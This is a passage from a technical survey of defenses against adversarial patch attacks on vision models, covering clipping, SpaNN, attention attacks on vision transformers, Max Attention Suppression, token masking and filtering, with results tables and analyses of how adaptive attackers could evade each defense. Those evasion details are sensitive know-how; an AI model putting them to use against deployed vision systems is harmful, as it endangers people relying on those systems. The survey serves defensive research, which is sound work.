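An attack that maximizes β · damage − (1 − β) · excess selects C when β is below 0.5 and A when β is above 0.5. No value of β selects B. If the alarm goes off at an excess of 6, the results would suggest that every undetected patch is harmless, even though B evades detection and does damage of 4. An attack that maximized damage while keeping the excess below 6 would find B.

The experiments also didn't test the kinds of patches that, as explained earlier, least need large activations. The segmentation patches covered at most about 9% of the image, and all the patches were universal.

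For segmentation, the attack was designed to corrupt as many pixels as possible across the whole image, not just those next to the patch. For detectors, the digital patches were designed to cause wrong class labels, and the APRICOT patches to cause false detections, so neither test included hiding attacks.

### Clipping inside the detected region

Covering a region also removes any useful information in it. If a black rectangle replaces a patch on a person's shirt, the detector must recognize the person from what remains visible. *Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2022) proposed a milder intervention, known as APE. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) names its two parts APE-masking and APE-refinement. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, it first uses outlying features from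 several layers to find the suspicious region, then clips the outliers within that region in the first layer's output.

APE combines the location step of Z-Mask with the clipping of FNC. It changes only the extreme values inside the located region, so a false alarm should do less harm than it would with masking. But neither step stops a patch whose features are not outliers. Adversarial clothes lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN with APE to 0.05%, even though the pattern had been optimized only against the undefended detector.

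### SpaNN: many thresholds for several patches

All these methods need a threshold above which an activation counts as suspicious. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, argue that the best threshold changes with the network, the images and the attack, and that an attacker can adapt to any single threshold. They also note that many defenses assume only one patch. SpaNN therefore applies 20 thresholds and examines how the pattern of strong activations changes from one to the next.

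SpaNN adds up the channels of the first convolutional layer at each position, which gives a single grid. It then applies thresholds from 0% to 95% of the grid's highest value, in steps of 5%. At each threshold, it marks the positions whose values reach the threshold and groups neighboring ones into clusters with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance. SpaNN requires at least four adjacent positions for a cluster, so scattered points do not count.

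SpaNN records four numbers for each threshold: how many positions it marked, how many clusters they form, the average distance between positions within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. These numbers form four curves of 20 points each. A small neural network takes the curves as input and gives the image a score between 0 and 1.

The curves differ because a patch concentrates strong activations in one place. Han and colleagues had already found this in the first layer of ResNet-50, where the 200 strongest positions formed a single cluster in about 75% of patched images but more than three clusters in over 75% of clean ones. Two patches may produce two dense clusters instead of one, but these persist at high thresholds, where the activity of a clean image has mostly broken up.

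Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained the small network only on images with one patch and tested it on images with one, two or four. The table shows detection accuracy on ImageNet for attacks that had fooled ResNet-50. Half the images were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Themis covers dense regions of first-layer activation one at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. Jedi looks for regions with irregular pixels, and NapGuard is the patch detector mentioned earlier.

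| Patches per image | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% |

Themis was slightly better with one patch but close to guessing with four, since covering one patch leaves the others in place. SpaNN's accuracy hardly changed. Each added patch increased the attacked area, which may have made detection easier. But in a test on photographs of people, two patches had the same total area as one, and SpaNN's accuracy still rose from 90.2% to 95.1%. That test used a natural-looking pattern that SpaNN had not seen in training.

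SpaNN depends only partly on known attacks. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version on clean images alone, with random numbers in place of the attacked examples. With failed attacks now counted as well, its accuracy for single patches on ImageNet was 93.8%, compared with 96.6% for the standard version. On Pascal VOC the drop was larger, from 95.7% to 84.2%.

Like HyperNeuron, SpaNN detects attacks but does not restore the correct prediction. Its clusters could, however, be a starting point for locating the patches.

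The adaptive test of SpaNN covered only single patches against the detector YOLOv2, although SpaNN was built for attacks with several patches. The attack minimized a weighted sum of its usual loss and SpaNN's score, with seven weights and five patches for each. As the weight on evasion rose, the patches lost their effect on the undefended detector faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect them. This resembles the trade-off for Z-Mask, but the attack is harder to carry out well. Marking positions above a threshold and counting clusters are all-or-nothing steps, so a slight change to the patch usually doesn't change the score, and the gradient is zero. The attacker has to replace these steps with smooth approximations, and the measured robustness is only as reliable as those approximations.

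## Limiting how much attention one image region can receive

Feature norm clipping did little to protect the vision transformer Swin-S, where attention can spread a patch's effect to distant tokens. Several defenses for transformers therefore limit the attention weights, so that the patch's tokens contribute less when the other tokens are updated.

### How one key captures nearly every query

The weight that token i gives to token j depends on the score s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, the scaled dot product of i's query and j's key. The softmax turns a moderately higher score into a much higher weight. If a query has a score of 0 with 196 of 197 tokens, the remaining token receives half of the weight at a score of 5.3 and 99% at a score of 9.9.

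To affect the whole image, a patch needs a key that scores highly with nearly every query. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain when this is possible. Write each query as the mean of all queries, q̄, plus its own deviation r_i. If the patch moves its key by Δ, its score with query i changes by

(q̄ · Δ + r_i · Δ) / √d

The first term is the same for every query. If q̄ is long compared with the deviations, the queries form a tight cluster away from zero, and moving the key toward that cluster raises nearly all the scores. If q̄ is zero, any movement raises some scores and lowers others.

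Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on random token vectors whose entries had mean μ and variance 1. They multiplied each vector by w to get its key and by −w to get its query, so a nonzero μ puts keys and queries in separate clusters. The attacker could change each entry of one token by at most ε. An attack succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token at least 99% of their attention weight. The attacker needed a smaller ε as w, d or μ increased.

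A short calculation shows why. Subtracting ε from every entry of the token raises its score with query i by

w²ε (μ√d + z_i)

where z_i varies from query to query with mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are centered (μ = 0), about half the scores rise and half fall. With μ = 1 and d = 64, the average rise is eight times the standard deviation between queries, so practically every score rises.

Trained vision transformers tend to meet all three conditions. Their vectors are long, and the normalization step before attention adds a learned offset, which leaves the inputs uncentered. Many implementations also add separate offsets to queries and keys. A large w corresponds to a matrix with a large top singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Lovisotto and colleagues measured this value for the matrix that combines the query and key weights in the first layer. It was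 0.8 before training. After training, it was 61 in ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same design but a different training recipe.

### Attacks that raise the patch's scores

Ordinary attacks make little use of this weakness. A patch can change the attention weights or the values they multiply, but the softmax is almost flat where a weight is close to 0 or 1. In the models Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than through the values. An attack that follows only the gradient of the classification loss therefore mostly changes the values.

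Their attack, Attention-Fool, also optimizes the patch for a high average score between the queries and the patch's key, measured before the softmax. One version raises only the score with the class token, the extra token whose final state goes to the classifier. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a separate patch for each. Each patch was 16 × 16 pixels and covered exactly one token in the top left corner, which is 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image and 0.17% of a 384 × 384 image. The table gives accuracy for the stronger of their two optimizers.

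| Model | Clean | Attack on the classification only | Attack also on the class token's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

ViT-T's accuracy was already 0% without the attention goal, so its result with the goal is little evidence about attention. ViT-B at 384 pixels is better evidence, because adding the goal cut its accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. The goal made almost no difference to DeiT-B at the same resolution. Placing the patch in the corner also helped ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell to 31.1% when the patch was in the center.

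*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar attack, developed at the same time, but it raises the attention weights after the softmax. With a patch on one token, DeiT-S had 16 points lower robust accuracy than ResNet-50, although it had been more robust to faint noise. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two attention goals within the same attack, without Patch-Fool's method for choosing the patch's position. ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy against the Patch-Fool goal and 0.1% against Lovisotto and colleagues' goal. The flat softmax is a plausible reason, since only the Patch-Fool goal's gradient passes through it.

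The effect was even stronger on DETR, an object detector that passes a convolutional network's feature map to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues optimized patches both to make DETR miss objects and to draw more attention to the patch in the first attention layer only. With a ResNet-101 backbone, a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, lowered mAP from 54.4% to 2.1%, and a patch under 0.49% of the image lowered it to 3.3%. Without the attention goal, mAP fell only to about 32% for both sizes. DETR was more robust with a ResNet-50 backbone, where mAP was 21.0% against the larger patch.

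These tests used only 100 images, but a control experiment supports the explanation. When Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the one targeted token with its counterpart from the clean image, mAP on the ResNet-101 version rose from 2.1% to 48.9%, so nearly all the damage had passed through one token out of at least 625. The hiding patches discussed earlier sit on the person they are meant to hide, but this patch was in a corner, because with global attention a patch can hide objects on the other side of the picture.

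### Evidence that attention is the cause

Vision transformers and convolutional networks usually differ in training as well as design, so for *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2022) trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with the same settings. An adversarial patch on one token fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images that both models had classified correctly, compared with 30.6% for ResNet-50.

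Ordinary image corruption reversed the order. When Gu and colleagues corrupted 160 of the 196 squares with effects such as noise, DeiT-small misclassified 22.1% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 43.4%. Attention maps suggest the difference arises because DeiT gives little weight to squares with ordinary corruption, whereas an optimized patch can attract weight. Mixer cuts the image into the same kind of squares but has no attention. Optimized patches fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-50.

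A patch works best when it fills a token exactly. When it was placed at random positions, where it could straddle several tokens, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. This matters for printed patches, because an attacker can hardly keep one aligned with the token grid when the camera is moving.

Some transformers restrict attention by design. Swin computes attention within small windows, and Gu and colleagues found Swin as hard to fool with their tiny patches as convolutional networks. That advantage does not extend to larger patches, since the 5% patches in the 2024 comparison described earlier fooled an undefended Swin-S almost every time.

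Many recent detectors use deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few keys, at positions the model selects. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that no single key can then receive attention from every query, but describes a two-patch attack that gets around this. One patch shifts the positions selected for nearby tokens toward the other patch. The paper's own attack disrupts attention with faint noise over the whole image, so there is no dominant patch token for a defense to limit.

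### Temperature scaling

Gu and colleagues proposed flattening the attention weights by dividing every score by a temperature τ greater than 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_m exp(s_im / τ)

If one token's score is higher than another's by 2, its weight is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large. With τ = 1.3, the ratio drops to 4.7. The aim is to keep a single token from dominating the update.

Temperature scaling works better against moderate capture than against extreme capture. In the earlier example of a query with 197 tokens, where all scores but one are 0, setting τ = 1.3 reduces a weight of 50% to 23%, but a weight of 99% only to 91%. The attacker can also get back to 99% by making the score 1.3 times as high, because temperature scaling sets no upper limit on a weight.

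*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* shows results for temperatures between 1.0 and 1.3. Gu and colleagues report that flattening made DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny harder to fool and rarely reduced clean accuracy, while Swin gained very little. They do not say whether they optimized the patches through the flattened attention, so it is unclear how well the method withstands an adaptive attack.

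Their claim that flattening brings each attacked token closer to its clean version is also too general. It is plausible when a patch has taken almost all the attention weight. But if the patch has hardly changed the attention, flattening can move the token further away, because it also changes the weights among clean tokens.

### Restricting the attention matrix

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on feature norm clipping, extended that approach to transformers in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers*. They found that patches usually produce tokens with large norms in the early layers, and that these tokens attract abnormal attention. Their defense restricts the attention matrix, the table of all attention weights, to reduce the patch's influence. They report better robustness to white-box universal patches on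 ImageNet, with satisfactory accuracy on clean images.

The finding connects feature norms with attention, since a longer key produces a larger score if its direction stays the same. But a token with a large norm does not always produce a long key, because standard vision transformers normalize each token before computing its key, which removes most differences in length.

### Max Attention Suppression

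Max Attention Suppression (MAS) sets a strict upper limit on every attention weight. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, designed it for segmentation models, where a patch can use attention to change the labels of pixels all over the image. For N tokens and a maximum weight T, MAS replaces each score s_ij with

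s'_ij = (c/2) · [ s_ij / (1 + |s_ij|) + 1 ], where c = ln[ (N − 1) · T / (1 − T) ]

and then applies the softmax as usual. The fraction s/(1 + |s|) lies between −1 and 1, however large the score is. Adding 1 and multiplying by c/2 moves the result into the range from 0 to c. The order of the scores stays the same, but the attacker can no longer raise one of them without limit.

The proof that no weight exceeds T takes only a few steps. The weight of token k for query i is

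a_ik = exp(s'_ik) / [ exp(s'_ik) + Σ_(j≠k) exp(s'_ij) ]

This weight grows with token k's own score and shrinks as the other scores grow. It is therefore largest when s'_ik equals c and the other N − 1 scores equal 0. Since exp(0) = 1,

a_ik ≤ exp(c) / [ exp(c) + N − 1 ]

By the definition of c, exp(c) equals (N − 1) · T/(1 − T). Substituting this and dividing the numerator and denominator by N − 1 gives

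a_ik ≤ [ T/(1 − T) ] / [ T/(1 − T) + 1 ] = T

The proof holds for every image and every patch. It requires T to be at least 1/N, because N weights that add up to 1 cannot all be smaller than 1/N. At T = 1/N, c is 0 and all tokens receive the same weight.

MAS does not guarantee a correct prediction, because it limits the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. Suppose a patch token has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 10, while all other value vectors have length 1. The patch then contributes a vector of length 1, and the other tokens together contribute at most 0.9. Clipping the values as well would prevent this. The patch's effect can also build up over several layers, because the tokens it alters pass the change on.

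### A cap on each token does not cap a region

A patch that covers several tokens can raise the score of each to the limit. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from Yuan and colleagues. With N = 197 and T = 0.1, exp(c) is 196 × 0.1/0.9, or 21.8, so a token with the highest possible score counts 21.8 times as much in the softmax as a token with the lowest. If one token has the highest score and the other 196 have the lowest, that token receives 21.8/(21.8 + 196), or 10%, of the query's attention.

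If a patch covers nine tokens with the highest score and the other 188 tokens have the lowest, the nine count as much as 9 × 21.8 = 196 of the others. Each of the nine receives only 5.7% of the attention, well below the cap, but together they receive 196/(196 + 188), or 51%.

This is the worst case, because the attacker does not directly control the scores of clean tokens. The last column of the table is instead for the case where every other token had an original score of 0, which MAS maps to the middle of the range.

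| Tokens under the patch | Share of the image | Patch's attention, other scores at the minimum | Patch's attention, other scores in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 31% | 9% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 51% | 18% |
| 16 | 8.2% | 66% | 29% |
| 25 | 12.8% | 76% | 40% |

The limit is much looser at the settings that Yuan and colleagues chose for segmentation, where they set T to 0.3 and mostly used patches 150 pixels wide. If each token represents 16 × 16 pixels, such a patch can fully cover a block of 9 × 9 tokens. In an image with 1,024 tokens, those 81 tokens could take up to 97% of a query's attention, or 64% if the other tokens' scores are in the middle of their range. The proven limit hardly restricts patches this large, so any protection against them must come mainly from the way MAS compresses high scores. Capping the attention on the whole region would require limiting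 the sum of the weights in a window, similar to the window that PatchGuard masks.

A lower T would tighten the limit but also make clean attention less selective. Yuan and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.6 and found the best robustness at 0.3. They explain that a very low T leaves too little difference between the weights of relevant and irrelevant tokens.

### Random attention dropout

Yuan and colleagues combine MAS with random attention dropout, which sets each attention weight to zero with probability p = 0.5. They call the combination the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM). Ordinary dropout is active only during training, but here it stays on when the model processes new images, so for any given query, a particular patch token has a 50% chance of contributing nothing.

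Dropout helps less when the patch covers many tokens. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the chance of removing all nine tokens of a 3 × 3 block for one query is 1 in 512. Dropout also removes half of the clean weights on average, so the patch's expected share hardly changes. Standard implementations divide the surviving weights by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate, to keep their average constant. If RAM does the same, a surviving weight of 0.3 becomes 0.6, so the limit T applies only before dropout.

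### Results for segmentation

Yuan and colleagues first compared undefended models on ADE20K, a collection of labeled scenes with 150 classes. They placed a 150 × 150 pixel patch in the lower right corner and optimized it to make the model replace every class in the scene with one that did not occur there. They scored the attack by the mIoU between the model's output and the attacker's target labels, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

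The score was 5.86% for a model without attention, 29.25% for one with local attention and 74.57% for one with global attention. Maps of the effective receptive field showed the same order, from a fairly small area without attention to almost the whole image with global attention.

These three models also differ in other ways, but further comparisons suggest that attention explains their different results. A ResNet-50 with global attention added to its features scored 40.42%, although the rest of the network was convolutional. PoolFormer, which has a transformer's layout but replaces attention with local averaging, scored only 9.57%.

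The next table shows how RAM and temperature scaling changed the results. Clean mIoU measures agreement with the correct labels, and attack mIoU measures agreement with the attacker's labels. The undefended scores differ slightly from those in the first comparison.

| Model | Clean mIoU: none / temperature / RAM | Attack mIoU: none / temperature / RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal with ResNet-50 (global) | 42.1% / 41.9% / 42.0% | 40.4% / 32.0% / 14.6% |
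| Segmenter with ViT (global) | 49.7% / 44.8% / 49.1% | 70.4% / 57.0% / 53.8% |
| UPerNet with DeiT (global) | 45.4% / 44.1% / 44.7% | 79.2% / 75.1% / 51.7% |
| SeMask with Swin (local) | 49.4% / 45.9% / 48.6% | 30.6% / 22.5% / 18.3% |
| UPerNet with Swin (local) | 47.6% / 47.4% / 46.8% | 22.8% / 18.0% / 14.3% |

RAM lowered the attacker's score by 17 to 27 points with global attention and by 8 to 12 points with local attention. RAM lowered clean mIoU by less than one point on every model. On Segmenter, temperature scaling protected almost as well as RAM but lowered clean mIoU by almost five points.

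MAS accounts for nearly all of the benefit. On SegFormer, another model with global attention, the attacker's score was 49.3% without a defense, 46.8% with dropout alone, 34.1% with MAS alone and 33.7% with both.

RAM prevented many pixels from receiving the attacker's chosen label, but most of them were still labeled incorrectly. Without an attack, SegFormer labeled about 82% of pixels correctly. Under attack, not counting the pixels under the patch, it labeled 7.6% correctly without a defense and 13.9% with RAM. Temperature scaling lowered SegFormer's accuracy to 3.2%.

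The protection also weakened as the patch grew, as expected from the region calculation. On SegFormer, RAM reduced the attacker's score by 57% (from 31.7% to 13.7%) for a patch 100 pixels wide, but by only 23% (from 55.6% to 42.7%) for a patch 175 pixels wide.

When the attacker wanted any wrong labels rather than particular ones, RAM and adversarial training performed about equally well. On Cityscapes street scenes with patches 100 pixels wide, SegFormer's mIoU against the correct labels was 23.6% under attack with no defense. RAM raised it to 32.7%, and a form of adversarial training that took about three times as long raised it to 32.9%. Combining the two raised it only to 33.5%.

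### Attacks optimized through the defense

Yuan and colleagues ran ten attacks against models with RAM, using gradients from the defended models. Two of the attacks were new and designed for this defense. One adds a reward for uneven attention weights, and the other rewards the total weight the patch receives. AutoAttack, a general-purpose combination of four attacks, was stronger than both on all three models they tested. Against RAM it scored 39.1% on SegFormer, 60.4% on UPerNet with DeiT and 21.1% on SeMask. These are better estimates of RAM's robustness than the lower figures from the default attack. RAM still helped, since the scores without it were 58.4%, 84.5% and 33.9%.

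Tests with the two new attacks probably underestimate what an adaptive attacker can achieve. Both attacks measure attention after MAS and the softmax, so their gradients pass through the compressed scores. The slope of s/(1 + |s|) is 1/(1 + |s|)², which is 0.01 at a score of 9. The attack therefore receives almost no signal from tokens whose scores are already extreme. On SegFormer and UPerNet with DeiT, adding either attention goal weakened the default attack.

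Attacking the original scores avoids this problem. Yuan and colleagues adapted Attention-Fool, which does this, and it scored 34.1% on SegFormer and 57.0% on UPerNet with DeiT, better than the default attack's 33.7% and 51.7% but still below AutoAttack. Dropout makes the search harder in a different way, because each gradient reflects one random choice of weights. An attacker can average the gradient over many such choices. The one averaging attack in the comparison is described as using random changes to the image, such as rotation and added noise, so it may not have averaged over dropout's random choices.

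## Removing or replacing suspicious tokens in vision transformers

Under Max Attention Suppression, nine patch tokens could still receive about half of a query's attention. A defense can instead mask those tokens completely by subtracting a very large number, before the softmax, from every score that involves their keys. The exponential of such a score is practically zero, so the softmax divides the attention among the remaining tokens. If every layer applies the same mask, the masked tokens cannot influence any other token.

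Capping attention doesn't require locating the patch, but excluding tokens requires deciding which ones to remove. If the defense misses even one patch token, that token can take most of the attention. Suppose nine patch tokens equally share 99% of a query's attention, so each has 11%, and all other tokens together have 1%. Excluding eight of the nine raises the last one's share to 11/(11 + 1), or 92%. A mask that is too large removes parts of the scene that the model needs.

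### Outlying features and high attention

Mu and Wagner (2021), in *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention*, turn attention into a form of robust aggregation by having it mask outlying features. But a feature is an outlier only in comparison with others, so a single bird against a plain sky may stand out as much as a patch does.

High attention is another possible sign of a patch. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, found that patches are active in only a few layers. Their defense, ARMRO, finds tokens that receive high attention in those layers, which are typically in the middle of the network, and covers the corresponding squares of the image with the image's average value. Liu and colleagues report that it detects more than 95% of adversarial patches.

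The choice of layer matters because a patch can affect the result without receiving much attention at the end. Once it has altered other tokens, they carry its effect forward. Attention rollout, a standard way to trace such indirect influence, is part of a related defense by Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*. Let W_l be the matrix of attention weights in layer l and I the identity matrix, which represents the shortcut that carries each token's old state past the attention step. Rollout computes

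A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I, and Ã_l = A_l Ã_(l−1)

For example, suppose token B gives the patch a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and the class token gives B a weight of 0.6 in the second. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, which assigns the patch an influence of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on the class token through B, even though the class token never attends to the patch directly.

Sun and colleagues also tested ARMRO on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, with patches on four of a transformer's 196 tokens. They report that 3.9% to 9.8% of the attacks still succeeded. (They define this rate as the share of attacked images classified correctly, which must be a slip, because they treat lower rates as better.) The test favored ARMRO because the attacks, Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool, are designed to draw the transformer's attention to the patch, which is what ARMRO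 looks for, and because neither attack was adapted to the defense.

ViTGuard detects attacked images without locating the patch. It hides a random half of the image's squares, reconstructs them from the other half with a separate network, and then does the same for the remaining squares. If the class token's attention or state differs too much between the original and the reconstruction, ViTGuard rejects the image. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it missed fewer than 1% of the patch attacks on CIFAR. However, the only adaptive test used faint noise instead of patches. On CIFAR-100, this noise fooled the undefended model 55.8% of the time and the defended one 24.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues note that the random masking made the attack harder to optimize, but they do not describe averaging over many random masks, so a stronger attack might succeed more often.

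### Excluding every region in turn

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) runs the transformer many times on the same image, each time with an attention mask that excludes a different region. Together the masks cover every place where a patch of the assumed size could be, so the method doesn't need to recognize the patch. It accepts the original prediction if all runs agree with it and issues a warning otherwise.

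PatchCensor's guarantee applies when all runs on a clean image give the correct label. Wherever an attacker puts the patch on that image, at least one mask excludes it completely, so the run with that mask still gives the correct label. If the patch changes the original prediction, the two predictions disagree and PatchCensor issues a warning. This holds for every patch up to the assumed size, including one optimized with full knowledge of the masks.

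A patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, can touch a block of up to 3 × 3 tokens. A 14 × 14 grid has 144 such blocks. Masks of 4 × 4 tokens, placed two tokens apart, cover all of them in 36 runs of the model, but each mask hides 8% of the image, compared with 5% for a 3 × 3 mask. The method needs no further training, and Huang and colleagues chose a transformer for it partly because transformers tolerate missing squares well.

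On ImageNet, PatchCensor reached 81.8% clean accuracy and 67.1% certified accuracy for 2% patches. Clean accuracy counts correct predictions even if the runs disagree, so the 14.7-point gap consists of images that the model classified correctly but for which at least one mask changed the answer. PatchCensor would issue false warnings for these images. Its certified accuracy also reflects a weaker guarantee than PatchGuard's, which ensures the correct label under attack. PatchCensor ensures only that a wrong label triggers a warning, and an attacker can still trigger warnings at will.

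### Filtered-ViT

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) designed Filtered-ViT for images with several adversarial patches. Its filter works on pixels before the image becomes tokens, although the paper describes it as part of the transformer. The filter replaces each pixel's color with a kind of median of the colors around it. Derandomized smoothing, the voting method discussed with PatchGuard, then splits the filtered image into many partial views, and a vision transformer classifies each one.

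A color has three numbers, so an ordinary median doesn't apply. The vector median of a window W is the color in it with the smallest total distance to all the others:

x̂ = argmin over x_i in W of Σ_j ‖x_i − x_j‖

For example, the average of four gray pixels (100, 100, 100) and one red pixel (255, 0, 0) is the reddish (131, 80, 80), but their vector median is the original gray. If three of the five pixels were red, the median would be red.

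Filtered-ViT uses a weighted version that can also return colors not present in the window. For pixel i, it finds the color z that minimizes Σ_j w_ij ‖z − x_j‖, with weights

w_ij ∝ exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / σ_c²) · exp(−‖u_i − u_j‖² / σ_p²) · (1 + λa_j)

Here u_i is the position of pixel i, a_j is a score between 0 and 1 for the attention pixel j receives, and σ_c, σ_p and λ are settings. The filter computes this median for windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. It then averages the three results, giving more weight to windows whose colors are closer to their median.

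Removing the first of these factors lowered robust accuracy by 4.8 points, and removing the last lowered it by 3.4, even though both seem to work against the filter's purpose. The first gives the most weight to pixels that resemble the central one, so a lone red pixel on a gray wall could largely keep its color. The last gives extra weight to pixels with high attention, which many patches attract. Removing either factor also lowered clean accuracy, so they probably preserve details that the classifier needs.

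The size of the windows is a more serious limitation. A patch that covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image is about 22 pixels wide. For pixels more than three pixels from the patch's edge, even the largest window contains only patch pixels, so the filter can blend the patch's own colors but cannot restore the background. These pixels make up about half the patch's area, or about three quarters for a patch covering 4% of the image.

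Khanal and colleagues tested the defense on ImageNet with LaVAN patches in the corners of the image. The table compares it with Smoothed-ViT, which uses the same voting method without the filter.

| Patches | Filtered-ViT clean | Filtered-ViT robust | Smoothed-ViT clean | Smoothed-ViT robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 85.1% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 43.8% |
| Two of 1% | 84.2% | 51.9% | 76.6% | 42.5% |
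| Four of 1% | 79.8% | 46.3% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| One of 2% | 77.4% | 46.7% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| One of 4% | 67.5% | 36.7% | 64.7% | 35.3% |

With a single patch, the filter's advantage in robust accuracy shrinks from 9.4 points to 1.4 points as the patch grows from 1% to 4% of the image, as expected from a filter that can restore the background only near a patch's edges. This limitation also explains why four small patches harmed Filtered-ViT less than one large patch of the same total area.

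With four patches, Filtered-ViT was ahead by 15.1 points in robust accuracy and 16.5 points in clean accuracy, so much of its lead may have little to do with resisting patches. Clean accuracy also depends on the patches, which is odd because clean images contain none. The models may have been trained or configured separately for each setting.

Here, an image counts toward robust accuracy only if the true class passes the vote-margin test of derandomized smoothing. This is stricter than requiring the correct label, so the usual robust accuracy could be higher than 46.3%. However, passing the test does not prove robustness, because the margin formula assumes a single patch and the filter spreads a patch's influence by up to three pixels on each side.

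The attack did not account for the filter or the voting. The filter is deterministic, so an adaptive attack would not need to average over random choices and could compute gradients through the weighted median. Such an attack would probably use broad areas of uniform color, which a 7-pixel window hardly changes. Placing the patches in the corners also helps the defense. If the views are vertical strips, the two patches on the left lie in the same strips, as do the two on the right, so the four patches affect no more strips than one patch on each side would.

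Khanal and colleagues also tested the method on medical images without attacks. In one chest X-ray, a standard vision transformer mistook a pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, compared with 36% for Filtered-ViT. In a brain scan, false findings of small hemorrhages fell from 85% to 58%. Each result comes from a single image, so it illustrates a possible use but doesn't establish an error rate.

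### STRAP-ViT

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) changes suspicious tokens before the first attention layer, when each token still represents only its own square of the image. It measures how much each token's pattern of entries differs from the normal pattern at that position, then randomly transforms the most unusual tokens.

To make the entries comparable, STRAP-ViT applies a softmax to each token, which gives a list p. The reference q is the average of these lists over clean images. The difference between the two is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

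JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is highest when all entries are equal. The JSD is 0 if p and q are identical and at most ln 2, about 0.69. The token's score is the square root of the JSD.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed that tokens under a patch tend to have higher entropy, but entropy alone can miss a change. For example, the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy even though their values are swapped. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0.37, which gives a score of 0.61.

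STRAP-ViT selects the K tokens with the highest scores, where K is 2, 4 or 8. For each one it randomly chooses one or more of three operations and applies them in random order:

- Shorten the token to a maximum length, as in clipping.
- Multiply it by a matrix that shrinks it, and add a fixed vector.
- Replace it with its own softmax.

The last operation nearly erases the token, since the 768 entries of a ViT-B token then add up to 1. The random choice is meant to prevent an attacker from preparing a patch for one known operation. But the three operations can form only 15 different sequences, which is a small number to average over. The defender can also randomize the operations' settings, however.

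### STRAP-ViT's results

On ImageNet, the defense lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy from 80.5% to 80.1%. The table shows the model's accuracy under attack for three kinds of patch. The GDPA attack uses a neural network to generate patches.

| Attack | Patch width | No defense | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 40 pixels | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 50 pixels | 1.2% | 78.3% |
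| LaVAN | 40 pixels | 7.4% | 79.2% |
| LaVAN | 50 pixels | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA | 40 pixels | 31.9% | 77.2% |
| GDPA | 50 pixels | 12.9% | 76.1% |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues summarize their results as within 2 to 3% of the clean baselines. This is true for the first two attacks, but accuracy was 4.4 points below the baseline with the larger GDPA patch and 7.1 points below with five patches. The results for two, three and four patches are unusable because all the accuracy figures are identical to those for single GDPA patches of 40, 45 and 50 pixels, almost certainly due to a copying error. Another table lists an accuracy of 100.3%, which is impossible.

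The number of transformed tokens, K, is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say the selected tokens should cover at least half the patch. Each token represents 256 pixels and a 40-by-40-pixel patch has 1,600, so two tokens can cover at most 32% of it, and covering half takes at least four. If a smaller share was enough, that may be because these patches were optimized for a model that uses all their tokens. An attacker who expects the defense to transform some of these tokens can optimize a patch that still works with the rest.

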